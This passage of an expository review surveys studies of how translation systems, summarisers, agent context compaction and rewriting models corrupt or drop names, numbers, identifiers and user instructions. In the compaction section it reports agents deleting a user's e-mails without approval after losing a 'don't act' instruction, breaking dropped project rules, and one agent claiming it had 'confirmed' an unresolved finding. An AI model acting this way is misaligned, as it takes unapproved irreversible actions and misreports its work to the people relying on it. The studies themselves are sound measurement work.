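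The error is plausible because Rajab and Ramadan are both men's names and months of the Islamic calendar, and Asad is both a man's name and a month of the Afghan one. Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, have no capital letters, so a program can tell a name from a month only from context. If it translates the name as a month, the name on the application no longer matches the one on the passport.

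Other cases from the same group involve words that a translator should translate. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes an Afghan woman's affidavit in which every "I" had become "we". The authorities rejected her application. Another applicant had described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but can mean "my father" in colloquial Spanish. The software chose the literal meaning, and the authorities at first refused asylum. The group says both applicants won after its translators intervened.

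These accounts come from an organisation that supplies human translators and mainly sees the applications that went wrong. A refusal can also have several grounds, so a mistranslation in the file didn't necessarily decide the case. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* quotes one of its translators as saying that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if they relied on machine translation. That figure is one person's estimate and isn't based on a count of errors.

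### Doses and discharge instructions

American hospitals usually have telephone interpreters, and many have printed sheets on common illnesses in several languages, but they often lack a way to translate a doctor's own note to one patient. Many doctors turn to Google Translate for such notes. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* gives the example of telling someone to come to the ophthalmology clinic at 8 am on Thursday. Nearly everything in that instruction is a protected span. A prescription has even more of them in less space, with a drug, a number, a unit and a frequency in half a line.

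Some of these spans should change in translation. English "0.5 mg" becomes "0,5 mg" in German, and a patient who misses the decimal mark takes ten times the dose. Leaving a word untranslated can be as dangerous as changing it. "Once" is the Spanish word for eleven, so a Spanish speaker can read "once" a day on a half-translated label as eleven times a day.

The older studies tested versions of Google Translate from before ChatGPT, so their results are outdated. In a pilot study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, raters gave the translations of "Stop smoking" full marks in both Spanish and Chinese. Scores fell as the English got harder, especially in Chinese, and some of the Chinese sentences could have led patients to delay getting care. A sentence by the professional Spanish translator could also have caused harm, so human translation is not an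 error-free standard.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 on translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The hospital's medical translators assessed the results. Overall scores were similar, but ChatGPT-4 did better in Albanian, by a margin that chance alone would very rarely produce. The translators found no harmful errors in its output. Current models are several generations newer than ChatGPT-4.

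That is encouraging, but if *n* independent translations contain no harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred translations without a harmful error are compatible with a rate of one in 33, and it would take about 3,000 to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. The researchers also wrote the test instructions themselves, so these may have been tidier than notes from a busy night shift. And a translation can score high overall even when one digit is wrong.

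### Three causes, and who notices

A spinner garbles a term because it doesn't treat the words as a unit. Marking the term would be enough to prevent that, as would a glossary that a translation system has been trained to follow. When a name is also a month, the program can handle either reading but picks the wrong one, so it needs a list of the people in the document, which a clerk could supply from the passports.

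Plain digits mostly survive paraphrasing, even in Spinbot-style prose, but quantities written partly in words can change. One medical paper copied a description of a water leak detector without credit. In the original, a resistance falls to "less than a few hundred kilohms". In the copy, as quoted by Cabanac and colleagues, the value is "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms". The two figures written in digits in the same passage, 1.2 volts and 6 microamps, are unchanged, so a program that compared only digits would have missed the error.

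As with misquotations, which errors we hear about depends on how they are discovered. Readers notice absurd terms but miss fluent wrong ones. Reporters learn of asylum cases from applicants who found a translator or a lawyer, while applicants who never challenged a refusal have no one to compare the two texts. Testing before use avoids this selection bias. De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *MaTIAS*, report on a tool that translates notices for residents of seven Belgian asylum reception centres. They evaluated each language separately and judged the output in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, too poor to use. Staff who don't read Tigrinya could not have seen this from the notices.

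## Translation tests: does the text that should stay the same stay the same?

Staff at a Belgian reception centre who don't read Tigrinya can't judge how well a notice has been translated into it, but they can check the phone number. Because a phone number is the same in every language, a program can check it too, so researchers can test a translation system on thousands of sentences before anyone relies on it.

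### Nine kinds of string to copy

*Do Not Change Me* (Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek, 2025) tests eight translation systems on 36,000 sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian. Each sentence contains one string that a translation should leave unchanged. The strings are e-mail addresses, web addresses, phone numbers, emojis, social media handles, IP addresses (which identify machines on a network), IBANs (international bank account numbers), ISBNs (which identify books) and codes that mix letters and digits.

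Google's Gemma 2, a small openly available model, wrote 20,000 sentences for each kind of string in each language. The researchers discarded sentences that were in the wrong language, had grammar errors or did not contain exactly one string of the right kind. They kept 1,000 of the remaining sentences per kind and language, spread evenly over short and long sentences. Each system then translated every sentence into the other three languages, producing 108,000 translations per system.

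The researchers used regular expressions, patterns that describe what a string looks like, to find the strings again in the output. The pattern for an e-mail address, for example, requires letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and an ending. A translation passed only if its string matched the source exactly. If a string had changed, they measured the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other.

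The tests left out dates and ordinary numbers because their correct form depends on the language, so requiring an exact match would penalise correct conversions. The results therefore apply to spans that need copying, not to doses, prices or deadlines.

The table shows the percentage of strings each system copied exactly, averaged over all twelve translation directions. The last column excludes emojis.

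| System | All nine kinds | Emojis | Other eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 95.9 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Google Translate | 93.3 | 98.6 | 92.7 |
| MADLAD 7B | 85.4 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| mBART | 81.6 | 2.1 | 91.6 |
| M2M100 | 81.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 |
| NLLB | 78.4 | 5.3 | 87.5 |
| SeamlessM4T | 69.1 | 0.7 | 77.7 |
| OPUS | 45.7 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

EuroLLM is a language model trained partly on translations between European languages. OPUS is a family of small models that each translate in one direction only. The other open systems are translation models that cover between about 50 and 400 languages.

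Five systems lost nearly every emoji. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to the systems' vocabularies, which have no token for most emojis and can't encode them byte by byte instead. When emojis are excluded, mBART scores within about a point of Google Translate and overtakes MADLAD, so the ranking depends heavily on emojis, whose loss rarely matters much. An average that gives emojis and bank account numbers equal weight is a poor guide for someone who translates invoices.

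IP addresses, phone numbers and ISBNs were the easiest for systems to preserve. Strings that contain words were harder, even for Google Translate, which altered or dropped about one e-mail address in seven and one web address in nine. It turned "www.irgendwohin.com" into "www.somewhere.com", and the Polish handle "@klimatyzacja" into "@airconditioning". In these cases, the system translated the words because it failed to recognize that they were part of an address or handle.

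IBANs were the most common source of Google Translate's one-character errors, with 339 cases. Because IBANs contain no words to translate, these errors are more likely failures to copy the text than translation mistakes. One altered IBAN consisted mostly of zeros, the kind of repetitive string in which frontier models still lost track of their position in 2026.

Results also depended on the direction of translation. Google Translate kept 97% to 99% of the strings when translating from English, but only about 90% from German. MADLAD kept 98% from English to Polish and 47% from Polish to Ukrainian. OPUS ranged from 81% (English to German) to 15% (German to Ukrainian). Only EuroLLM was steady, at 95% to 98% in every direction. An older test set, ACES, had 100 examples of strings to leave alone, all from English to German. That was one of the two easiest directions in the new test, so a system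 could do well on the old examples and still be unsafe for translating Polish into Ukrainian.

One possible reason for the advantage of English is that addresses made of English words appear in texts in every language, so systems have seen many translations that leave them unchanged. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Causes of the errors

Accuracy showed no visible relation to sentence length, even though more context might make it clearer that a string is an identifier. OPUS did worse on long sentences.

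Errors were more common in longer strings, at least in the weaker systems. In OPUS, the chance of an error correlated strongly with the number of tokens in an e-mail address (0.82) or a web address (0.72), which fits each token adding a small risk. In EuroLLM, the correlation was weak and could be due to chance.

Wisniewski and colleagues also suspect that accuracy depends on how a system splits a string into tokens. EuroLLM reads a long number one digit at a time, so it only has to distinguish ten digits, while OPUS reads mostly in pairs, of which there are a hundred. The evidence is thin, since the correlation between finer splitting and accuracy across seven systems was 0.39, and one that strong would arise by chance about four times in ten. EuroLLM also has 120 times as many parameters as each OPUS model, which could by itself explain the accuracy gap between them. Larger models were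 not always much more accurate, however. EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 89.1% against 95.9% for the larger one, but the two sizes of MADLAD scored within a point of each other.

Comparing two prompts gives some idea of how many errors were recognition failures. EuroLLM received either a general translation prompt or the same prompt plus a sentence telling it to leave numbers, e-mail addresses, emoticons and similar elements unchanged. The added sentence raised the larger model's accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, removing about a fifth of its errors, but it removed only 7% of the smaller model's errors. Either most of the remaining errors were copying slips, or a general instruction is too weak and the model needs the particular string to be marked.

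The extra sentence, an instruction to keep numbers unchanged, would be harmful in ordinary use. A model that followed it would leave "0.5 mg" in a German leaflet instead of changing it to "0,5 mg". The test could not detect this error because it contained no ordinary numbers.

### What one string per sentence leaves out

The artificial sentences make the comparison precise. Each system translated the same 12,000 sentences for each kind of string, so chance shifts a score by about half a point at most. The error count doesn't depend on a reporter or lawyer noticing the mistakes.

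The drawback is that many of the sentences are nonsense. Gemma was prompted for something "random and creative", and one result was a German sentence about old rats who play cards and have a passionate discussion in front of a telephone number, followed by a garbled word that contains "political". In Google Translate's Polish version, the rats discuss politics and the number is missing. Another sentence combines wind chasing yellow leaves with an IP address, which the German translation left out. A system that produces a coherent translation of such a sentence will drop whatever doesn't fit. In a real letter, the phone number follows words like "call us on", so the test probably overstates how often systems leave strings out.

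In other ways the test is too easy. Each sentence has only one string, so a system can't mix two up. If a translated invoice swaps the supplier's account number with the customer's, each number still matches the source. Errors also add up over a document. At EuroLLM's 95.9%, a document with twenty such strings would keep them all intact about 43% of the time if errors were independent. The test can't show whether errors in real documents are independent, or as frequent.

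The tests cover only strings that a regular expression can find, such as IBANs. They leave out people's names, quotations and legal terms, which a regular expression can't recognise and which make up most of the published cases. The open systems had at most nine billion parameters, so that they would run on a consumer graphics card. Today's frontier models copy random strings almost flawlessly, so they would probably make fewer slips in IBANs, but we can't infer from this whether they would still translate the words inside a web address.

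Some newer tests use whole documents. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds annual competitions in which research teams translate the same texts. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the 2026 general task had 3,277 core documents in 16 language pairs, including news and social media posts with HTML tags and software text in JSON, a format that labels each piece of text with a key. Translations must preserve handles, web addresses, hashtags, the HTML, and, in JSON, the keys and the placeholders that a program later fills in, according to *ESTS at WMT26* (2026). The official checker requires a reference translation to contain exactly as many markup elements as its source, so it catches a lost tag but not a tag placed around the wrong words.

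### Names in court judgments

A human translation can show which names should stay the same when no pattern can find them. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues used this method on Indian court judgments in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026). About 830,000 people speak Mizo, mainly in the northeast Indian state of Mizoram, but the high court responsible for the state writes its rulings only in English. Professional translators translated complete judgments into Mizo. The researchers fine-tuned a version of NLLB, one of the weaker systems in the table above, on 11,522 of the resulting sentence pairs and tested it on 1,000 others.

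The translators had copied 842 mentions of names word for word, counting places, case numbers and dates as names. The model reproduced 814 of them exactly (96.7%), corrupted 15 and left out 13. It also kept 203 of 208 abbreviations. The 96.7% isn't comparable to NLLB's 78% on the artificial sentences, because the language pair and kind of text are different and this model was fine-tuned for the job.

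Some names were simply corrupted, such as "District Councils", which became "District Council" and may now refer to a different body. In the most interesting error, the model replaced the court's "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" with the act's standard title, "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". Singh and colleagues count this as an error because the court did not use that form.

Whether replacing the court's name for an act with its official title is an error depends on what the translation is for. Readers can find the act under either name, and a translator of EU law would be expected to use the official title. But a judgment is also a record of what the court wrote, and a reader who compares the two texts will find a citation in the Mizo that isn't in the English. The client could settle the question with one line of instructions. Exact-match scoring doesn't help because it counts the official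 title and a wrong title as the same failure.

The change was harmless because both forms name the same act, but the habit behind it is more worrying. Without consulting a list of statutes, the model most likely wrote the form that was more common in its training data. India also had a Code of Criminal Procedure of 1898. If a model replaced that year with the more familiar 1973, it would send the reader to the wrong law, and nothing in the wording would reveal the error.

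The model kept too many ordinary legal terms in English. Mizo has no traditional vocabulary for common-law concepts, so the translators also kept many English words. They almost always kept words for institutions and legal instruments, such as "court" and "affidavit", but usually translated words for people's status and for outcomes, such as "accused" and "conviction". In 150 of 230 sentences with legal terms, the model made the same choice as the translator. In 50 it kept an English word where the translator had used a Mizo one, and in 19 it did the reverse. Keeping "evidence" in English is a minor fault if the reader knows the word, but in five sentences the model chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, for example by turning "accused" into "troublemaker".

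A model that copied every difficult word would have done well on the names but badly on these sentences. A test that contains only strings to copy can't detect this.

### Titles and names that should change

J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden* ("Young Holden") in Italian and *L'attrape-cœurs* in French. A translator has to know or look up such a title, because copying it or translating it word for word gives the wrong title.

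Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, report on a competition about names of this kind, including those of films, books, dishes, landmarks and places of worship. They drew candidates from Wikidata, a public database that lists the names of things in many languages. They kept only well-known items whose English name, and its literal translations, shared less than half of their characters with the established names in French, German, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4 wrote a short question about each item, such as whether *The Catcher in the Rye* is a book. At least three native speakers translated each question into each of ten languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and listed every name that would be acceptable in the translation.

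The organisers' measure, M-ETA, is the share of names that a system got right. If *N* is the number of names in the test, *e*ᵢ the name that the system wrote for item *i*, and *E*ᵢ the set of acceptable names for it, then

M-ETA = (number of items for which *e*ᵢ is in *E*ᵢ) / *N*.

M-ETA checks each translated name against a list of names that annotators accepted. This is more forgiving than an exact match against a single answer, but it can reject a correct name that the annotators didn't think of. The final ranking combined M-ETA with COMET, a general measure of translation quality. COMET alone could give two systems nearly the same score even when one got far more names right.

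Some teams used the Wikidata ID of the named thing to look up its name in the target language, while others had only the sentence. The best submission with the ID scored 89.1 on M-ETA, compared with 77.1 for the best without it. RAGthoven's GPT-4o system got 45.3% of the names right with a retrieval step but no ID, and 88.5% with the ID and the Wikidata entry.

Most of the weaker entry's errors therefore came from missing knowledge. GPT-4o could write a novel's Italian title when given it. The best entry without the number came from a team that searched Wikidata for the name before translating, so a program can close much of the gap by finding the right Wikidata entry itself.

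No entry reached 90% across all ten languages, even with the number. Conia and colleagues give two reasons. Some systems failed to recognize the established title in the prompt as the right one and translated the English title literally, apparently because the two looked too different. Others used the established title but did not fit it to the sentence's grammar.

These percentages do not apply to names in general. The organisers looked for names that differ sharply between languages, while a news report contains far more names like "London", which becomes "Londres" in French and which every system gets right. The test also uses only short questions about one thing each, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The results are better evidence that a lookup helps than of how often a current model would get a film title wrong.

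### Following a glossary

A company that wants a particular term for a part has to supply it, because a model can't be expected to guess it. WMT (2026) tested translation with supplied term lists in the fourth edition of its terminology competition. In the main track, systems translated texts of about 2,000 words each from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque. The texts covered engineering and technology, and for Polish also medicine. Systems received one dictionary for the whole collection, so most entries were irrelevant to any given text.

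Each system translated the texts three times, first without a dictionary, then with the proper one (in which "camshaft" becomes "wał rozrządu"), and then with one made of ordinary words picked at random from the texts, such as "entire". The random dictionary is a control. If it helped as much as the proper one, the benefit would come from having hints of any sort rather than from the terms.

The main score, term success, is the percentage of terms for which the prescribed translation appears in the output. It compares dictionary forms, because Polish and Basque nouns change endings depending on their role in the sentence, and a correct ending should not count as an error. The organisers also measured whether a system translated each term the same way throughout a text, whether the terms were grammatical in context, and how good the translation was overall.

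*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the official term success scores of the eight best of 22 entries, with the proper dictionary.

| Entry | Average | English–Polish | Spanish–Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4 | 93.6 | 99.1 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| COZY (flash) | 95.4 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| HW-TSC | 95.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| COZY | 95.0 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
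| Agentic-Sonnet | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| TaT | 94.5 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 93.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 |

Agentic-OPUS and Agentic-Sonnet probably use Anthropic's Claude models, judging by their names. If so, a leading commercial model in 2026 follows a glossary about as well as the human translation does, and SalamandraTA, an open model with seven billion parameters, is only one or two percentage points behind. At 95.7%, a manual that uses listed terms 200 times would contain about nine in some other form, compared with seven in the human translation.

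In Polish, five of the eight entries beat the human reference, but that doesn't make them better translators. In an example from Liao and Melero, the dictionary gave one Polish term, "klapa bagażnika", for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to say the same thing twice. A human editor would remove the repetition and lose a point. When Liao and Melero had their own model polish its translations, it also sometimes deleted terms that the score required, so they had to add a rule rejecting any edit that lowered the term score. Some of the missing 4% are therefore places where following the list exactly would produce a silly sentence.

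A system may also score well partly because it would have chosen many of the glossary's terms anyway. Liao and Melero ran an earlier version of their model on a large collection of medical sentences without a term list, and it produced every expected term in 47.5% of them. The run without a glossary matters because it shows how many terms a system gets right on its own. A fair measure of how well a system follows a glossary would count only the terms it would otherwise have translated differently.

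Scores were higher a year earlier. The 2025 competition used English texts with a separate term list for each sentence, and the top entry averaged 99.1% into German, Spanish and Russian. WMT concludes that systems are nearly perfect on single sentences and much less reliable on documents. The languages also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to length. One cause of the lower scores is specific to long dictionaries. SalamandraTA's pipeline passes on only the entries it finds in each part of a text, and if it fails to match an inflected word to its entry, the model never receives the prescribed term.

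Models did less well in a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts. According to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a summary by the organisers, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, their best baseline, at correcting translations using a glossary. Models in general remained well behind human experts at following expert terminology. The results may differ from WMT's partly because the Turkish competition also asked systems to find the technical terms in a text and match them to their translations. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, so the gap with human experts may have narrowed.

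## Summarisation studies: wrong names and numbers in short versions

A summary may leave out names and numbers that a translation must keep, so a missing name is weak evidence of an error. Researchers therefore usually check whether the source supports each name and number in the summary.

A summariser has to choose which details to keep, merge sentences that were far apart, and use fewer words. Merging can attach a number to the wrong event. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article about a volcano in Indonesia. The article mentions that an earlier eruption, in 2014, killed more than a dozen people, but the summary reported at least 11 deaths in the new eruption.

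Shortening also leaves gaps that a model can fill with details from its training. A sentence that introduces a politician normally gives a first name and an office. If the article has neither, the model may supply both.

### Entity precision

Nan and colleagues (2021) turned the check for names into a score, *entity precision*:

entity precision = (names in the summary that occur in the source) / (names in the summary)

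If a model summarises the pump notice from the first section as "Marta Lindgren of Halvorsen Pumps told dealers in Sweden to stop selling the HX-4410B", the summary's entity precision is 2/4, or 50%, because the notice contains Marta Lindgren and HX-4410B but not Halvorsen Pumps or Sweden.

Leaving a name out does not lower the score, which is appropriate because summaries have to omit details. But "Dealers told Marta Lindgren to stop selling the HX-4410B" scores 100% even though it reverses who told whom.

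### Absent from the source, but true

A BBC article about asylum seekers referred to "Mr Juncker". BART, a language model from 2019, wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" in its summary. The article gave neither the first name nor the office, but both were correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) uses this example to distinguish whether the source supports a detail from whether the detail is true.

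"Hallucinated but Factual!" (Cao et al., 2022) checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's summaries of BBC articles. If the article did not support a detail, the researchers looked it up elsewhere, for example on Wikipedia.

| Detail in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
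| Taken from the article, but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

About 30% of the details were not in the article, and slightly more than half of those were true. Adding Juncker's title is unfaithful in the strict sense, though it helps a reader who has forgotten who he was. Adding such details is risky because knowledge from training goes out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, and a model trained before then could add the same title to an article from 2020.

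Searching the article for the words of each detail identified unsupported details with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for a classifier that Cao and colleagues trained for the task. At telling true details from false ones, the word search was 81% accurate and the classifier 91%. The classifier also used a language model's estimates of how probable each detail was with and without the article. However, Cao and colleagues left the 55 misused details out of this comparison. A word search misses these errors because the words do occur in the article.

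The 30% partly reflects BART's training data, XSum, which uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. Journalists often put names and figures in that sentence and don't repeat them. Zhao and colleagues found that 55% of the summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% contain one that also appears in the article. Some of the other quantities may appear there in another form, but a model trained on these pairs still learns to write figures that aren't in the article.

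### Detecting wrong quantities

Zhao and colleagues focused on quantities because readers rarely notice an incorrect one unless it is far off. Their program, HERMAN, covers dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third", and plain numbers.

HERMAN learned from examples of right and wrong quantities to label each quantity as verified or unverified. The researchers labelled the journalists' summaries correct and made the wrong versions by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the same article, so a date could only replace a date. On test data, HERMAN found 71% of the wrong quantities, counted by their first word, and 75% of its "unverified" labels were right.

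A summariser can produce several candidate summaries with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. HERMAN scores each candidate by how well the article seems to support its quantities and selects the one with the highest score.

After this re-ranking, a larger share of the summary's words appeared in the journalist's version, but the summary covered a slightly smaller share of the journalist's words. In a small trial, people preferred the re-ranked summaries. Neither result directly measures how many wrong numbers were removed. Re-ranking can't help when every candidate summary is wrong.

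The wrong numbers in HERMAN's training data all came from elsewhere in the article, whereas summarisers also invent numbers. In one summary, a scam that took 5,000 from one victim became one that cost hundreds of customers "more than 100,000". The training data also counted the journalists' quantities as correct, though many were missing from the article, so HERMAN learned to accept some unsupported numbers.

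### Rates for current models

Comparable rates for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, though some recent tests sort errors by type. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a test on financial texts with ten categories, including swapped names, wrong numbers, reversed negations and confused dates. The categories overlap, since a wrong date fits under both numbers and time, and there is no separate category for units. GPT-4.1 judges each summary twice, and the summary is marked as containing an error if either judgement finds one. This catches more errors than a single judgement would but also raises more false alarms.

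The news audits by the BBC and EBU counted faulty quotations in AI assistants' answers, so they don't measure wrong names and numbers in summaries. The best recent evidence on lost details comes from agents, programs in which a language model does a task by taking actions, such as opening files or running tests, and reading the results.

### Agents that summarise their own work

Everything an agent reads and writes takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, most agent programs have a model summarise the work so far, then replace the history with the summary and continue. Developers call this *compaction*. Someone who reads a summary of a news article can open the article, but after compaction an agent often has only the summary.

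*Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), by Factory, a company that sells coding agents, compares Factory's own method with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on 36,611 messages from real programming sessions. One session began with error 401, a refused login, at the address `/api/auth/login`. After the session was summarised, the researchers asked the agent for the original error. With Factory's summary, the agent gave the code and the address. With Anthropic's, it gave the code but wrote "the authentication endpoint" instead of the address, and with OpenAI's, it recalled only that logins were failing. The vaguer answers are true, but a programmer who wants to reproduce the fault needs the address.

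All three methods did worst on questions about which files the agent had read or changed, scoring 2.19 to 2.45 out of 5. Factory's method scored highest overall, as might be expected because Factory ran the test, but even its summaries did poorly on these questions, despite having a section for files.

Identifiers that do reach the summary are usually supported by the source text. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for an agent in simulated apps. The prompt asked for several sections, including one for exact identifiers. A second model judged whether the apps' output or the previous summary supported each entry.

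| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The judge tends to call entries unsupported, so these rates are upper limits. But it only checked whether an entry contained information from the source, so an identifier with one wrong character might have passed. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a stricter check that extracts file paths, error names and test names and looks for them verbatim in the shortened text. Its results cover text shortened by fixed rules, not summaries written by a model. The check also gives full marks to any text that had no such strings, which raises the average.

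Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, also found omissions but no substitutions. They had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs, such as the concentration at which a cancer drug blocks a protein, from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and then asked it 20 questions. Claude answered 40% correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and never gave a wrong figure. With so few questions, the true rate of wrong figures could still be as high as 14%. The 40% also overstates how many of the 2,000 facts survived, because 3,000 characters have room for only about 55 of them. The researchers propose a rival way to store facts, so they had an interest in showing that summaries lose them.

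Summaries can lose facts in groups. *Delivery, Not Storage*, a 2026 paper on memory in coding agents, describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts once, including a build code and a rollback deadline, from a file that the researchers then deleted. Every later summary contained either all ten facts or none, so an average survival rate per fact would be a poor guide to any single summary.

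### Instructions from the user

A summary can cause harm by omitting an instruction, even one that contains no name or number. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails to delete and told it, "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left the instruction out.

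Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. In tasks where the instructions were there from the start, no method kept more than 28.6%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 81%, from 44 real coding sessions. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Wang and colleagues tested only instructions about how a task should proceed, while Salle and colleagues also included descriptions of the product the user wanted. The summaries lost only 6% of those descriptions, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly small or openly available models.

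Repeated compaction makes the loss worse because each summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7, so newer models may do better.

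When a summary loses an unusual setting, the model may use the usual one instead. One of the project rules that Zahn and Chana tested was a limit of seven retries instead of the default three. After three rounds of compaction, 46% of the rules remained, and the model confidently continued working and broke the lost ones.

Rewording an instruction can be as harmful as losing it. In one of Min and Chen's tasks, a user wanted to send a friend film titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to a to-do to send the list, and the agent sent every title, including some the friend had not asked for. Rewritten instructions like this accounted for 15 of the 35 failed runs they analysed. The user's original words were still in the agent's context, but the agent acted on the summary's version.

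### When leaving something out is a mistake

Two good editors will keep different names when summarising the same article, so a test of omissions needs a standard for what the summary should include. For an agent's history, the standard can be whether the agent still finishes its task when working from the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts, interrupted each one, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with summaries from the best, Claude Opus 5. Some tasks might have failed on a fourth attempt even without compression, so the summaries may not account for all of the loss.

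In the failed runs, omissions tended to go with repeated work, which used up the agent's remaining steps. Distortions, such as a guess stated as fact in the summary, more often went with early wrong answers. The harm from an omission depended on whether the agent could recover the detail. On web searches, where the findings existed only in the history, success fell from 53% to 35% as the interruption came later. On coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86%, partly because the changed files were still on disk.

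Keeping exact strings in a summary is not always enough for an agent to finish its task. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites repairs that agents completed with the full history but failed with summaries, even though the summaries kept the target file's name and most of the code strings needed for the fix.

A summariser also can't predict which details will matter. *KVMem* (2026) makes the logical point that two different histories can produce the same summary, and an agent that has only the summary can't tell them apart. If one server uses port 8080 and another 8081, "configured the server" describes both, which is adequate until a later step needs the port.

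The agent could look the port up again, but a fluent summary may make that less likely. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), a coding agent made about four to five extra file re-reads per task after compaction methods that simply deleted old output, compared with 2.4 after summaries. The agent can see that deleted output is missing, but it seems to be satisfied with a plausible paraphrase.

Woolford and Suzuki saw something similar when they replayed one coding session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent had worked out how to change how a program copies text. It kept to this plan in 24 of 35 runs when software preserved its visible messages verbatim, but in only 13 of 35 when a model summarised them. The summaries turned its open question into a finding that the change was impossible, and in one run the agent wrote that it had "confirmed" this earlier. This is a single case, chosen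 because compaction had gone wrong in it, and the verbatim method was the researchers' own.

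## Rewriting and editing tests: what changes when only something else was meant to

Readers expect a summary to lose some details, but someone who asks for better wording, or for one change in a long file, expects everything else to stay the same. Researchers check whether it did by comparing the text before and after, so they can count changes that no user noticed or complained about.

### Numbers in rewritten abstracts

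In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 research abstracts. They were studying programs that detect AI-written text, and checked whether the rewrites preserved the content.

The model rewrote each abstract in two steps. It first turned the abstract into bullet points. Then, seeing only the bullet points, it wrote a new abstract of up to 250 words for a general reader, so it could not restore any number the bullet points had left out.

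The researchers searched each of the 91,953 usable rewrites for the numerals of its original. They defined a numeral as a run of digits with any thousands commas, decimal part and percent sign. "CO2 levels rose by 3.5% across 1,200 sites in 2020" contains three of them, because the 2 in CO2 follows a letter and doesn't count. The score is

numeral retention = (original's distinct numerals that reappear in the rewrite) / (original's distinct numerals).

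The match is exact, so 0.37 rewritten as 37% counts as lost.

The median score was 1 under every version, meaning that at least half of the rewrites lost no numerals. This result is weaker than it sounds because about a third of the abstracts contain no numerals, and the researchers automatically gave those a score of 1. The median therefore reaches 1 once roughly a quarter of the other abstracts keep all their numerals.

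The mean scores ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer, both from Meta. Without the automatic 1s, the means fall to about 0.63 and 0.86. Maverick lost, on average, more than a third of the numbers in each abstract that contained any.

Nakajima and Mizuno show the lower tail only in a chart, but the mean and median put limits on it. A rewrite can lose at most 100% of its numerals, so a mean loss of 25% implies that at least a quarter of Maverick's rewrites lost one or more. The median implies that no more than half did. Among abstracts that contain numerals, the share that lost any is between 37% and 74%.

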